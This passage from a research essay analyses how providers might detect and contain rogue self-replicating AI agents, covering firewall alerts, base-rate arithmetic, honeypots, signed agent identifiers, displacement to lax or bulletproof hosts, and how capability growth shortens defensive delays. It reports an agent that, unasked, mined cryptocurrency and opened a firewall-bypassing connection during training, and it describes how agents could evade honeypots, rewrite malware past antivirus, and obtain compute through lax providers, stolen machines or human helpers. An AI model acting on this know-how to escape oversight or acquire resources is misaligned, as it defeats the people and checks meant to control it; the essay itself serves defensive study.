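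*Let It Flow* (2025), an account by Alibaba developers of training an agent called ROME, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers early one morning. The traffic included attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team assumed that somebody had misconfigured the servers or broken into them, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals across several training runs.

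The developers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic occurred while the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that it had started the actions responsible. It had diverted processors to mining and, in one instance, opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. Nobody had asked for these actions, and the tasks did not require them.

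This is good evidence that a host's ordinary security tools can catch an agent misusing compute, but weaker evidence that a host could recognise a rogue agent. The firewall produced the alert, but the explanation came from the developers' own logs, which a host renting servers to a stranger would not have. *Let It Flow* gives no date for the incident and no time between the first violation and the first alert, so we can learn little from it about how quickly a host would detect the misuse.

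With an outside customer, the host would probably send a message asking for an explanation. A developer whose agent had misbehaved would want to help, but a rogue agent would write the reply itself, and language models are good at writing plausible replies. The host could suspend the account anyway, but a mistake could take an honest company's website or product offline. If the host had checked the customer's identity, calling the person named in that check would be a better test.

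### What a website sees

A website can record how quickly a visitor acts, which pages it opens and what it writes. If the pattern looks automated, the site can set a puzzle, ask the visitor to confirm an identity, or close the account. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Lugoloobi and colleagues that used only a web-browsing agent's actions and timing to identify which of 14 models was driving it.

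Even if a site's operators know that a visitor is an agent and which model it uses, they still don't know whether anybody controls it. Many people now send agents to shop or do research for them. A freelance marketplace might see a rogue agent deliver good work on time and have no reason to investigate.

### Ten rogue accounts among a million

Rarity makes all of this harder. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, ten of which belong to rogue agents. Its detector flags 95% of rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, which would be impressive for a problem this new. The share of flagged accounts that are really rogue is:

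(0.95 × 10) / (0.95 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990) = 9.5 / 10,009 ≈ 0.1%

The provider gets about 10,000 false alarms for nine or ten true ones. If investigators spend half an hour on each alarm, checking them all takes about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Closing every flagged account would be quicker, but it would cut off about a thousand honest customers for each rogue agent.

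A second test helps a lot if it is independent of the first. This means that an honest account flagged by the first test is no more likely than other honest accounts to be flagged by the second, and the same is true of rogue accounts. The following table assumes that all tests have the same error rates and that the provider investigates only accounts flagged by every test.

| Number of tests | Rogue accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are rogue |
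|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 1 | 90% |

With two tests, the investigators' work falls to about 55 hours, and the provider misses only one rogue account in ten.

Real tests are seldom independent. If one flags accounts that are active day and night and another flags accounts that never pause between requests, an honest automated business will fail both. If half of the honest accounts that fail the first test also fail the second, the provider is left with 5,000 false alarms instead of 100. A more useful second test would draw on different information, such as whether the registered owner answers the phone. Overlap between tests also affects the true alarms, because an agent that imitates a typical customer well enough to pass one behavioural test may pass them all. Nobody can yet measure the 95%, because there are no known rogue accounts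 on which to test a detector.

Model companies already close too many accounts to investigate each one carefully. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company closed 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and the July edition reports 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. These totals cover violations of any of Anthropic's terms, including use from countries it does not serve, so they don't measure rogue agent activity. They do show that closing accounts is easier than knowing which ones to close.

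It is hard to tell how many of these closures are mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the company closed 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 decisions. About 4% of the appeals succeeded, but only about 3% of the customers had appealed. Some of the rest may have had a good case but opened an account elsewhere instead.

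### Decoys

One way to reduce false alarms is to monitor decoys, called honeypots, that honest users have no reason to access. A security team might set up a fake server with an obvious weakness, or leave a fake password in a file and wait for somebody to try it.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used decoys to look for AI agents among attackers on the open internet. They put deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses and hid instructions in the text that visitors would see, a technique known as prompt injection. An ordinary attack program ignores such instructions, but a language model may follow them. A human could follow them too, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

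The two tests work better together, because speed alone would not have distinguished AI agents from ordinary attack programs, most of which were just as fast. In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight looked like possible AI agents, roughly one in a million. Some of the eight are doubtful. In one session the visitor obeyed the hidden instructions but often waited more than ten seconds between commands, so it was probably a person. But the count also leaves out any agents that ignored the instructions, and ten addresses cover very little of the internet.

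Prompt injection has also become less effective. By November 2026, Pasquini and colleagues found it generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5, and it alerted the agent that it was in a trap. They designed decoys that reveal an agent when it uses them normally. For example, a fake server offers valuable passwords but first requires the visitor to name its model and write a short justification for the request.

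The justification matters more than the name, because models have recognisable writing habits. The researchers counted how often each sequence of two to five characters appeared in a text, then found the known model with the most similar profile. They used an agent's declared name when it seemed valid and its writing style otherwise, and picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. They also identified the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, in 92% of runs when choosing among four candidates. One clue was how long the agent's software waited for a reply before giving up.

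When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became useless, but the writing still helped identify the models. If a model is missing from the collection, though, the comparison would point to the most similar known model instead. Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI hacking tool that recognised common honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the warning signs, and 19% of the time when they didn't.

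Decoys can also slow an agent that has already broken into a network. In *Perry*, Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to steal data from an emulated company network. Without decoys, it succeeded in two of ten attempts. With each of three decoy arrangements, it failed all ten times and spent 88–92% of its commands on fake machines. An attacker with a 20% chance of success would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so any one of these results could be luck, but all thirty failures together are less likely to be.

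Singer and colleagues call the result early, and the model was nearly two years older than today's. In their experiments with scripted attackers, which follow a fixed strategy instead of consulting a language model, decoy machines that triggered no response delayed the attackers but rarely stopped them. Defenders did much better when touching a decoy led the system to restore the machine the attacker had come from, so decoys need to trigger a quick response.

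The main limit of these decoys against rogue replication is that they attract agents that break into computers, while an agent that pays for its servers may never touch one. Defenders could instead set up a fake compute seller that advertises cheap processors and asks few questions. But this would also attract honest customers looking for low prices, so the decoy would lose much of its advantage over an ordinary detector.

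### Identifiers that only honest agents carry

Another approach is to label legitimate agents so that investigators can concentrate on the rest. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) call for ways to trace an agent's identity and actions across systems, including where it came from and what its owner has authorised it to do. They also call for permission that depends on the agent's behaviour and can be withdrawn.

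Websites cannot rely on agents to name themselves accurately. Even when nobody had told them to hide, the agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested gave at least one false model name in 32% of runs. Most of these were names of retired models or placeholders rather than careful lies. A dependable identifier would need a digital signature. A registrar would link a secret key to the agent's owner, the agent's software would use the key to sign each request, and the website would check the signature.

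Rogue agents would have no reason to register, but the identifiers could still help investigators rule out honest agents. Suppose honest agents cause all 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example, because they behave most like rogue ones. If 90% of these honest agents carry a valid identifier, investigators can set them aside and look at the remaining 1,000. If 99% do, only 100 remain, as many as after a second independent test.

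This works only if rogue agents can't get identifiers. A valid signature shows only that the sender has the key, and criminals already steal API keys in large numbers. A rogue agent could also pose as a person, as it could with the proposed registers for agents that pay, so a provider can infer little from a missing identifier except on services that only programs use. Sellers of those services could refuse every unsigned request, but that would exclude honest developers who had not registered, so registration would have to be cheap and easy.

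Identifiers may be most useful against an agent that a company registers and later loses control of. The registrar can cancel the agent's key, and every website that checks signatures will then reject the agent. The agent could continue without its identifier, but it would lose access to any existing accounts that depended on the key.

### Why there is no reliable signature

Antivirus companies recognise malicious software partly by its signature, a feature such as a distinctive piece of code or an address it contacts. They find signatures by studying captured samples. Nobody has captured a rogue replicating agent, so there is no sample from which to derive a signature.

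A fixed signature might not work for long anyway, because an AI agent can rewrite its own tools. One Russian espionage group that Anthropic investigated had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. If so, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products stopped detecting it. An agent could do the same with its own software.

Behaviour may be harder to disguise than code, because a replicating agent has to go through the same steps whatever its code looks like. Tests with contained copies could record how those steps appear to a host. But ordinary cloud software behaves in much the same way when it automatically starts extra copies of a program to meet rising demand. A host might look for a combination of signs, such as a new customer whose software keeps multiplying without serving any visible users. Some honest research projects would also match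 this description, and a pattern learned from one model might not hold for its successors.

### Open-weight models on private hardware

When an agent runs an open-weight model itself, the company that made the model sees nothing. What others can see depends on whose hardware the agent uses.

| Where the model runs | Model company | Cloud host | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a model company's service | Every prompt and reply | Little: a small server with ordinary traffic | Behaviour and declared identity |
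| On rented processors | Nothing | Processor load, traffic and billing | Behaviour and declared identity |
| On private or hijacked hardware | Nothing | Nothing | Behaviour and declared identity |

The model company is the only observer that can read an agent's prompts, and it loses that access when the agent moves from its service to rented processors. The company renting out the processors still has some information and can switch the machine off. On private hardware there is no such host, and on hijacked household devices the network operator would see mostly encrypted traffic.

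None of these cases reduces a website's ability to detect agents. Methods like those of Pasquini and colleagues don't need the model company's help, so a site could in principle recognise the writing style of an open-weight model running on somebody's own computer. But thousands of honest people may be running the same model, and modifying it could change its style.

Few agents could stay completely hidden. An agent that sells its work has to deal with customers, and one that expands beyond its own hardware has to rent, buy or steal more. An agent might also use a stronger commercial model for tasks its own model cannot do. Each of these activities gives a provider another chance to notice the agent, but the chance is usually brief, and the provider would see only that part of the agent's activity.

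## Whether attackers can shift to other routes

An agent that fails one provider's identity check can apply to another, or stop trying to rent and look for compute elsewhere. Displacement is this kind of shift to another route, provider or country after defenders harden the first. If the remaining routes are nearly as good, hardening achieves little, so its value depends partly on the sellers and machines that the checks don't cover.

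### The arithmetic of alternative routes

A step with several independent routes fails only if every route fails. Its chance of success is therefore one minus the product of the routes' chances of failure:

p(step) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In the invented example, the compute step had a 0.7 chance of success. Suppose renting from mainstream providers, which would apply identity checks, succeeds with probability 0.6, and all other routes together succeed with probability 0.25. The step then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7. The table shows what happens as defenders harden renting, and then the other routes as well.

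| Renting | All other routes | Compute step | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.0224 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.0152 |
| 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.295 | 0.0094 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0080 |
| 0.06 | 0.025 | 0.084 | 0.0027 |

Cutting the chance of renting tenfold, to 0.06, lowers the step only to about 0.295. Closing renting entirely still leaves 0.25, because the other routes stay open however strict mainstream providers are. Perfecting an already good identity check is therefore a poor use of money, since going from 0.06 to zero might cost more than all the earlier improvements and would lower P only from 0.0094 to 0.0080.

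Within a step, defenders should usually start with the attacker's easiest route. Reducing one route's chance of success by a fixed amount lowers the step's chance by that amount times the chance that all the other routes fail. That multiplier is 0.75 for renting and only 0.4 for the other routes. Halving the other routes' chance of success first would lower the step's chance from 0.7 to 0.65. Once renting's chance is down to 0.06, the same halving would lower the step's chance from 0.295 to about 0.18.

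There may be no obvious second target, though. Five independent routes, each with a less than 6% chance of success, would combine to give the 0.25, and closing one of them would lower it to about 0.21.

Real routes are not fully independent. An agent without money can neither rent nor buy processors, so a payment control can weaken both routes at once. The formula also applies only if the attacker gets a full attempt at every route. An agent with time for only one attempt would choose the best route, so its chance of success would be 0.6 before hardening and 0.25 afterwards. For that agent, a tenfold cut in the chance of renting successfully has the same effect as closing the rental route, because it would switch to another route in either case.

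Displacement can also make the remaining routes more likely to succeed, because the attacker now puts all its effort into them. If this raised their combined chance from 0.25 to 0.4, closing renting would cut P by 43% instead of 64%. But attackers usually prefer their first choice for a reason. If copies that used the other routes were half as likely to get through installation and persistence, closing renting would leave P at 0.004, not 0.008.

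### What the alternatives cost

The alternatives differ in price, in how many copies they could support and in how many people could expose the agent.

| Route | Cost | Scale | Who could expose or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax providers | Market price plus a premium | Limited by their spare capacity | Their suppliers, payment companies and police |
| Purchased hardware | High, and mostly in advance | Grows slowly, with each delivery | Sellers, landlords and installers |
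| Stolen compute | Little money, but constant effort | Potentially wide, until owners react | Owners who notice the load or the bill |
| Human helpers | Wages, or the effort of deceiving them | Limited by recruitment | Any of the helpers |
| Smaller models on ordinary machines | Little per machine | Very wide, but slow and less capable | Device owners, manufacturers and network operators |

Buying hardware suits only an agent with plenty of money and time. If an H100 costs $25,000, the 32 needed for a trillion-parameter model would cost $800,000, about as much as renting them for 14 months at the price assumed earlier. They would draw about 45 kilowatts, roughly as much as 37 average American homes, and somebody would have to receive, install and repair them. But no host could suspend the agent's account, so the agent might find it easier to persist. Growth would be slow, because each additional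 copy would cost another $800,000.

An agent that steals compute avoids identity checks and payment monitoring. However, owners of advanced processors can sell any spare time on them, so they have a reason to notice when someone else is using it. Ordinary office and home computers get less attention, but they are not very useful to the agent because they can run only small models.

Human helpers mainly serve to make the other routes possible, for example by opening an account or accepting a delivery, but they could also expose the operation. Suppose each helper has a 5% chance per month of exposing all of it, through a mistake, a change of heart or a dispute over money. An operation with ten helpers would then have only about a 5% chance of going six months without being exposed. An agent could limit the damage by telling each helper very little, but it would still have to replace those who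 left.

### Smaller models on ordinary machines

The last route in the table is the one most likely to improve by itself. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) used test scores from more than 5,000 open models to track how large a model had to be to reach a given average on six tests. For an average of 35%, the size needed fell about tenfold in a year. If that continued, abilities that now take a trillion parameters would take only 30 billion in about a year and a half.

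This extrapolation is shaky. The best model in the collection averaged only 52%, so the trend comes from models of fairly modest ability. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to do well on these tests without making them more useful. And tests of mathematics or general knowledge are a poor guide to whether a model can maintain a server for weeks.

Puri then estimated the processing power needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases, assuming models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten Nvidia V100s, data-centre chips introduced in 2017, would be enough for even the highest estimates and would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. Such campaigns consist mainly of short texts, recordings and pictures, whereas replication requires a long series of correct actions, and Zhou and Freeman found that small models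 still make mistakes in these.

Puri also measured some ordinary workloads, including transcribing customer service calls and predicting protein structures, and found they needed more compute than the harmful campaigns. This is further evidence against trying to catch small models by lowering compute thresholds.

Small models can also make stolen compute more useful. Clark describes a research prototype that uses open-weight models to break into computers and then runs the models on those computers.

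For now, this shift makes an agent slower and less capable. An agent as slow as the model on Anthropic's Android TV boxes would struggle to earn money or react to defenders. Strict checks on rented processors can therefore help even if they only push agents towards weaker models, though this benefit will shrink as small models improve.

### The dispute over paying for compute

People who have thought about rogue replication disagree about whether defenders could close the paid routes. One of the clearest exchanges took place on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, after Segerie (2024) warned in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that the world was approaching a point of no return.

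Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought the threat was overrated. He expected rogue agents to live on the fringes of society and spend much of their effort avoiding shutdown. He thought any crimes they committed to fund themselves would be hard to stop, but that paying for compute would be "relatively easy to stop". He also argued that size would make them easier to detect, because an agent that spent millions of dollars on compute would be a large criminal organisation, and the more work its copies did, the more chances others would have to notice it.

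Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that legitimate compute would be so easy to restrict, because defenders would have to stop agents from buying or renting the standard eight-processor servers that many businesses use. Hjalmar Wijk, one of Kinniment's co-authors on the 2023 evaluation, added that untracked processors were spread around the world and that many sellers asked for very little identification. He expected some other countries to keep looser rules even if the United States and its allies became strict, perhaps to attract AI developers. Another participant reported renting three eight-processor servers the week before without any identity check.

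Wijk doubted only that governments could shut down every rogue agent. He thought they could shut agents out of most of the world's supply of AI processors, and he did not expect agents to get even 5% of it. He also thought the agents' position would worsen as sellers took more care with newer chips. Ngo mainly argued that rogue agents could not grow large without being caught. Both could be right, because keeping agents from renting thousands of processors is much easier than keeping them from renting eight.

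Events since 2024 support Wijk on small orders, because US law still doesn't require a check on every small customer. Ngo's view is more plausible for a world with universal checks. Épiphanie Gedeon thought such checks "could be quite feasible" and would greatly slow an agent's first steps. Ngo also argued that governments able to coordinate on slowing AI development could throttle rogue agents. Greenblatt thought the agents might be considerably harder to cut off. That seems right, because a slowdown mainly concerns a few large companies, while a small rogue agent could rent compute from almost anyone.

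### When one provider sets the level for all

A theory of public goods helps to explain why the least careful seller matters so much. A public good is something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it, such as a flood barrier. Economists had usually assumed that the total was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered cases in which the smallest contribution determines the result, as when each member of a community looks after one link of a chain. Hirshleifer (1985) gives the formula as:

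X = min xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the contribution of member i, and X is the amount of the good that everybody gets.

For identity checks, xᵢ could be the share of rogue applicants that provider i refuses. Suppose 99 providers refuse 95% of them and one provider refuses 10%. The average refusal rate is about 94%, but an agent that finds the lax provider has a 90% chance of being accepted there. That chance would stay the same if the other 99 providers refused 99% of rogue applicants.

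Hirshleifer found that people under-provide a public good much less when the weakest link determines the total than when contributions add up, probably because nobody can rely on a neighbour to make up the difference. If a villager neglects one section of a dyke, the whole village floods, including the villager's own house. Hirshleifer used this to explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

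Compute providers have less incentive to be careful, because the harm from a provider's carelessness falls on others. Liability could help by making providers pay for some of the harm done by customers they failed to identify.

Under the minimum rule, the least strict provider may determine whether any rogue agent gets compute, but how many copies can run depends on the total capacity of all lax providers. A lax provider with 320 H100s could host ten copies of a trillion-parameter model, or 320 copies of a 30-billion-parameter one. Making nine out of ten lax providers stricter could greatly reduce how many copies the market could support, even though it might not keep any agent out entirely.

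The same problem arises with countries, on a larger scale. A government with few AI companies of its own may see strict checks as a burden and loose ones as a way to attract business. Other governments have some leverage, because its data centres need a continuing supply of advanced chips from abroad. But chips already there can run for years, and one country with loose rules could hold far more of them than one careless company.

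### Inside a host for criminals

Criminals have long had their own lax providers, known as bulletproof hosts, which rent out servers for abuse. In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, one of the larger ones. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses the seized records to study seven years of its business.

MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers belonging to ordinary hosting companies, often with a list of the kinds of abuse allowed. It had no network of its own. The servers came from 394 companies, most of which probably didn't know who was using them. Noroozian and colleagues checked the public registration records for 220 servers from the more reputable companies. For 76% of them, the records gave no sign that the company had passed the server's internet address on to anybody else, and no record mentioned MaxiDed.

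Resale makes the weakest-link problem worse because a lax seller does not need its own machines if it can rent them from companies that check only their direct customers. Any of those companies can then end up supplying people it would have refused.

The supply was also hard to cut off. Fifteen companies hosted half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold, but the merchants had hundreds of alternatives. The two leading merchants had only five of those 15 companies in common, so no small group seems to have been indispensable. Customers bought only 3,066 of the 14,931 server packages that explicitly allowed abuse, which left plenty of spare supply.

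Permission to misuse a server was not very expensive either. The median price of a physical server was $146 a month with permission for abuse and $95 without, a premium of about 54%. For virtual servers, which share a machine, it was $35 with permission and $25 without, a premium of about 40%. Packages for the riskiest activities had a median price about three and a half times that of packages that allowed no abuse.

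Even the lower premium could make a small copy unaffordable for a poor agent. The agent in the earlier example earned $2,500 a month and spent $1,800 on a small copy. A 40% premium would raise its rent to $2,520, so it would lose $20 a month instead of saving $700. An agent earning $10,000 a month could easily afford the increase. Pushing agents to a lax provider can therefore stop some of them even though compute remains available, as can the cost of avoiding payment controls.

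MaxiDed's customers also bore most of the risk. They paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company shut a server down early. This happened to 15% to 23% of abuse-tolerant servers, depending on the type of abuse allowed. Customers rented for shorter periods when their activities were riskier, so those with the riskiest packages lost a median of only six days' use when a server went down. Moving often would be harder for an AI copy that had to transfer two terabytes of weights each time.

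Noroozian and colleagues thought raising the host's costs was more promising. Over seven years, MaxiDed took in $3.4 million but made only about $280,000 before paying for staff and offices, and it was losing money by 2017. The researchers suggested that even a small increase in its costs might have made the business unsustainable.

That conclusion may be too hopeful. MaxiDed's owners also ran a file-sharing service called DepFile, a major hub for child sexual abuse material, on servers they got through the marketplace. DepFile made $4.4 million in profit but left about $400,000 in bills to MaxiDed unpaid. Noroozian and colleagues themselves suggest that the owners may have valued the hosting business mainly as a source of cheap servers. If so, they might have kept it open at a loss.

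MaxiDed is only one company, and it sold ordinary servers before the current AI boom. Advanced processors are scarcer and more expensive, so a similar marketplace for them might have far fewer than 394 suppliers, and those suppliers might screen renters more carefully. But the market for criminal hosting still exists. According to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), newcomers have replaced a group of dominant hosts, and the market is now more fragmented.

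### How much crime moves elsewhere

Payment card fraud shifted to other routes after British banks introduced chip cards and had customers enter a PIN instead of signing. As Böhme and Moore (2010) recount, fraud in shops fell, but criminals began using cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud on purchases made without presenting a card, such as those online, also rose much more than the banks had forecast. The banks had correctly expected losses from lost and stolen cards to fall within Britain, but had not foreseen how quickly criminals would change their methods.

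Terrorists have adapted in a similar way. US airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in 1973. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler analysed attacks from 1968 to 1988 and found that hijackings fell sharply after that, while other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors could not prevent, increased.

Ordinary crime often shifts less. In 2009, the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks, lighting or cameras. They found signs of displacement in 26% of their observations. In 27%, they found that crime also fell in places or forms the measure did not target. In the 13 studies that allowed a fuller calculation, crime that moved to nearby areas usually offset only part of the reduction.

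Rogue agents would probably switch routes more readily than the offenders in most of those studies. Many burglaries and car thefts depend on an easy opportunity close to home, and an offender who misses one may not look for another. An agent that needs compute to survive has reason to keep looking and can easily contact sellers all over the world, which makes it more like a professional card fraudster. Spammers, who also had a business to protect, mostly found another bank when they lost one.

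An agent rejected by one server rental provider can send much the same application to the next, but switching from rented servers to purchased hardware requires helpers, premises and a large sum of money. Blocked agents are therefore more likely to try another provider than to switch from renting to buying. This is a reason for rules that cover the whole rental market at once, because a rule for only a few large companies would let agents move to the providers it doesn't cover.

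A new measure can also protect places it does not cover, because offenders often don't know exactly where it applies and may avoid those places too. An agent that could not tell which providers checked identities thoroughly might also avoid several that did not. Sharing blocked identities between providers would strengthen this effect.

### Fixing each link as attackers find it

If attackers will switch routes anyway, defenders could wait to see where they go. Böhme and Moore examine this strategy in their "iterated weakest link" model. A defender faces several possible attacks and can block each with a separate countermeasure. The defender knows the price of every countermeasure but only roughly what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and makes the cheapest unblocked attack, but only if it is profitable. The defender can then respond before the next round.

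Their numerical example has 25 possible attacks. The defender expects the cheapest to cost the attacker $15,000 and each of the others to cost $1,000 more than the one before. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. If there is no uncertainty, the defender should block the 11 cheapest attacks. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the remaining 14 would cost the attacker more than they bring in.

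| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences if the choice is final | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

When uncertainty is moderate, a defender who can add protection later does best to start with fewer countermeasures and accept more attacks. The attacks reveal which links are weak, so the defender wastes less on the others. The return on security spending rises from about 31% to 53%. When uncertainty is high, a defender who can choose only once does best to buy no protection, while one who can respond later still has good reason to buy some.

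This is a reason to keep part of a budget in reserve, especially since nobody knows which route rogue agents would find easiest. But the result depends on the defender being able to absorb the losses. In the example, each successful attack costs the defender $25,000, and the defender's asset is worth $1 million.

A simpler calculation shows how the answer changes with the damage. Suppose a countermeasure costs c, there is a probability q that attackers will use the route it would block, and a successful attack does damage L. Blocking the route now costs c. Waiting costs q(L + c) on average, because if the attack comes, the defender suffers the damage and then pays for the countermeasure as well. Waiting is cheaper only if:

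L < c × (1 − q)/q

If q is 10%, the damage has to be less than nine times the cost of the countermeasure. A bank may well meet that condition and be able to wait for a few fraudulent payments before it responds. A lineage of rogue copies that nobody could shut down might do far more damage, and blocking its original route afterwards would not remove the existing copies.

Some successful replications would be easier to reverse than others. If a single copy gets onto a rented server, the host can delete it once somebody finds it. No host can delete copies on private hardware or scattered household devices. Defenders therefore have more reason to act early on those routes than on rented servers, but they also have the fewest means of acting there.

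Waiting is also a weaker strategy if the defender doesn't learn which attack succeeded. In Böhme and Moore's model the defender always does, but a rogue copy that paid its bills and caused no complaints might run for months without anyone learning which check it had passed. They also note that their model counts only the defender's own losses, and that public policy may have to make up for harm to others.

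Tests with supervised agents could give defenders some of the information they would otherwise get from real attacks. After each round, providers could strengthen defenses on the easiest route and test again to find the next weak link. But lax providers, whose checks most need testing, are the least likely to take part.

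## Whether the gain lasts or is only a delay

AI agents would keep improving even if defenders closed every easy route to compute, so a check that stops this year's agents might not stop next year's. Hardening could still be worthwhile if it only delayed replication. It would be worth much more if it slowed replication enough that defenders removed copies faster than new ones appeared, because the copies would then die out.

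### A formula for the delay

One way to estimate the delay is to use an agent's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, as an agent with a two-hour horizon typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

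Suppose the horizon doubles every D months, so that after t months it is 2^(t/D) times as long as it is now. If hardening makes a step as difficult as a task k times longer, agents catch up when 2^(t/D) = k, which gives:

delay = D × log₂(k)

A fourfold increase in difficulty takes two doublings to overcome, so the delay is 14 months if D is 7 and 8 months if D is 4. Each further doubling of difficulty adds only another D months. A hundredfold increase makes the step 25 times harder than a fourfold increase does, but the delay is only about 3.3 times as long.

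The delay ends when agents regain their old chance of success, but hardening can still have some effect after that. METR assumes that success falls with task length along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. If an agent has a 50% chance at a step and its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, a fourfold increase in difficulty cuts its chance to about 23%. This roughly halves the overall chance of replication, P. After the agent's horizon doubles twice, its chance is back to 50%, but it would have been about 77% without the hardening, so P is still about a third lower. The benefit fades as agents become almost certain to succeed with or without the hardening.

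### How fast agents are catching up

The main estimates of D come from METR and AISI, and they have been getting shorter. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) across all the models it had measured, but only 130.8 days (4.3 months) from 2023 onwards. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that its estimate for cyber tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

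The doubling time may be even shorter than 4.7 months. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old and new models. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million made the trend for the past year's models about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. If the 4.7-month trend steepened by the same amount, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

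| Doubling time (D) | Basis | Delay if 4 times harder | Delay if 10 times harder | Delay if 100 times harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 16 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 6.5 months | Software tasks, all models | 13 months | 22 months | 43 months |
| 4.7 months | Cyber tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 9 months | 16 months | 31 months |
| 4.3 months | Software tasks, from 2023 | 9 months | 14 months | 29 months |
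| 2.9 months | Cyber tasks, rough adjustment for a higher token limit | 6 months | 10 months | 19 months |

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. METR's previous set of tasks had become unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

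The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The formula for the delay doesn't use the horizon, so such an error would hardly affect the delay's length. It could, however, shift by about five months the date when agents can first complete a step, assuming a doubling time of 4.3 months.

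A bigger problem is that the same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length makes almost no difference to its difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A provider that replaced a three-minute sign-up form with a half-hour one could annoy honest customers and gain hardly any time before AI could complete it.

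D may also keep shrinking. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings together would take 10 × D. If the first doubling took 4.3 months, no increase in difficulty could then add more than 43 months of delay.

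On the other hand, AI may progress more slowly in real work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months at 4.3 months each. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If replication is more like messy real-world work than like a benchmark, the gain from hardening would last longer than the table suggests.

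### Obstacles that task length does not measure

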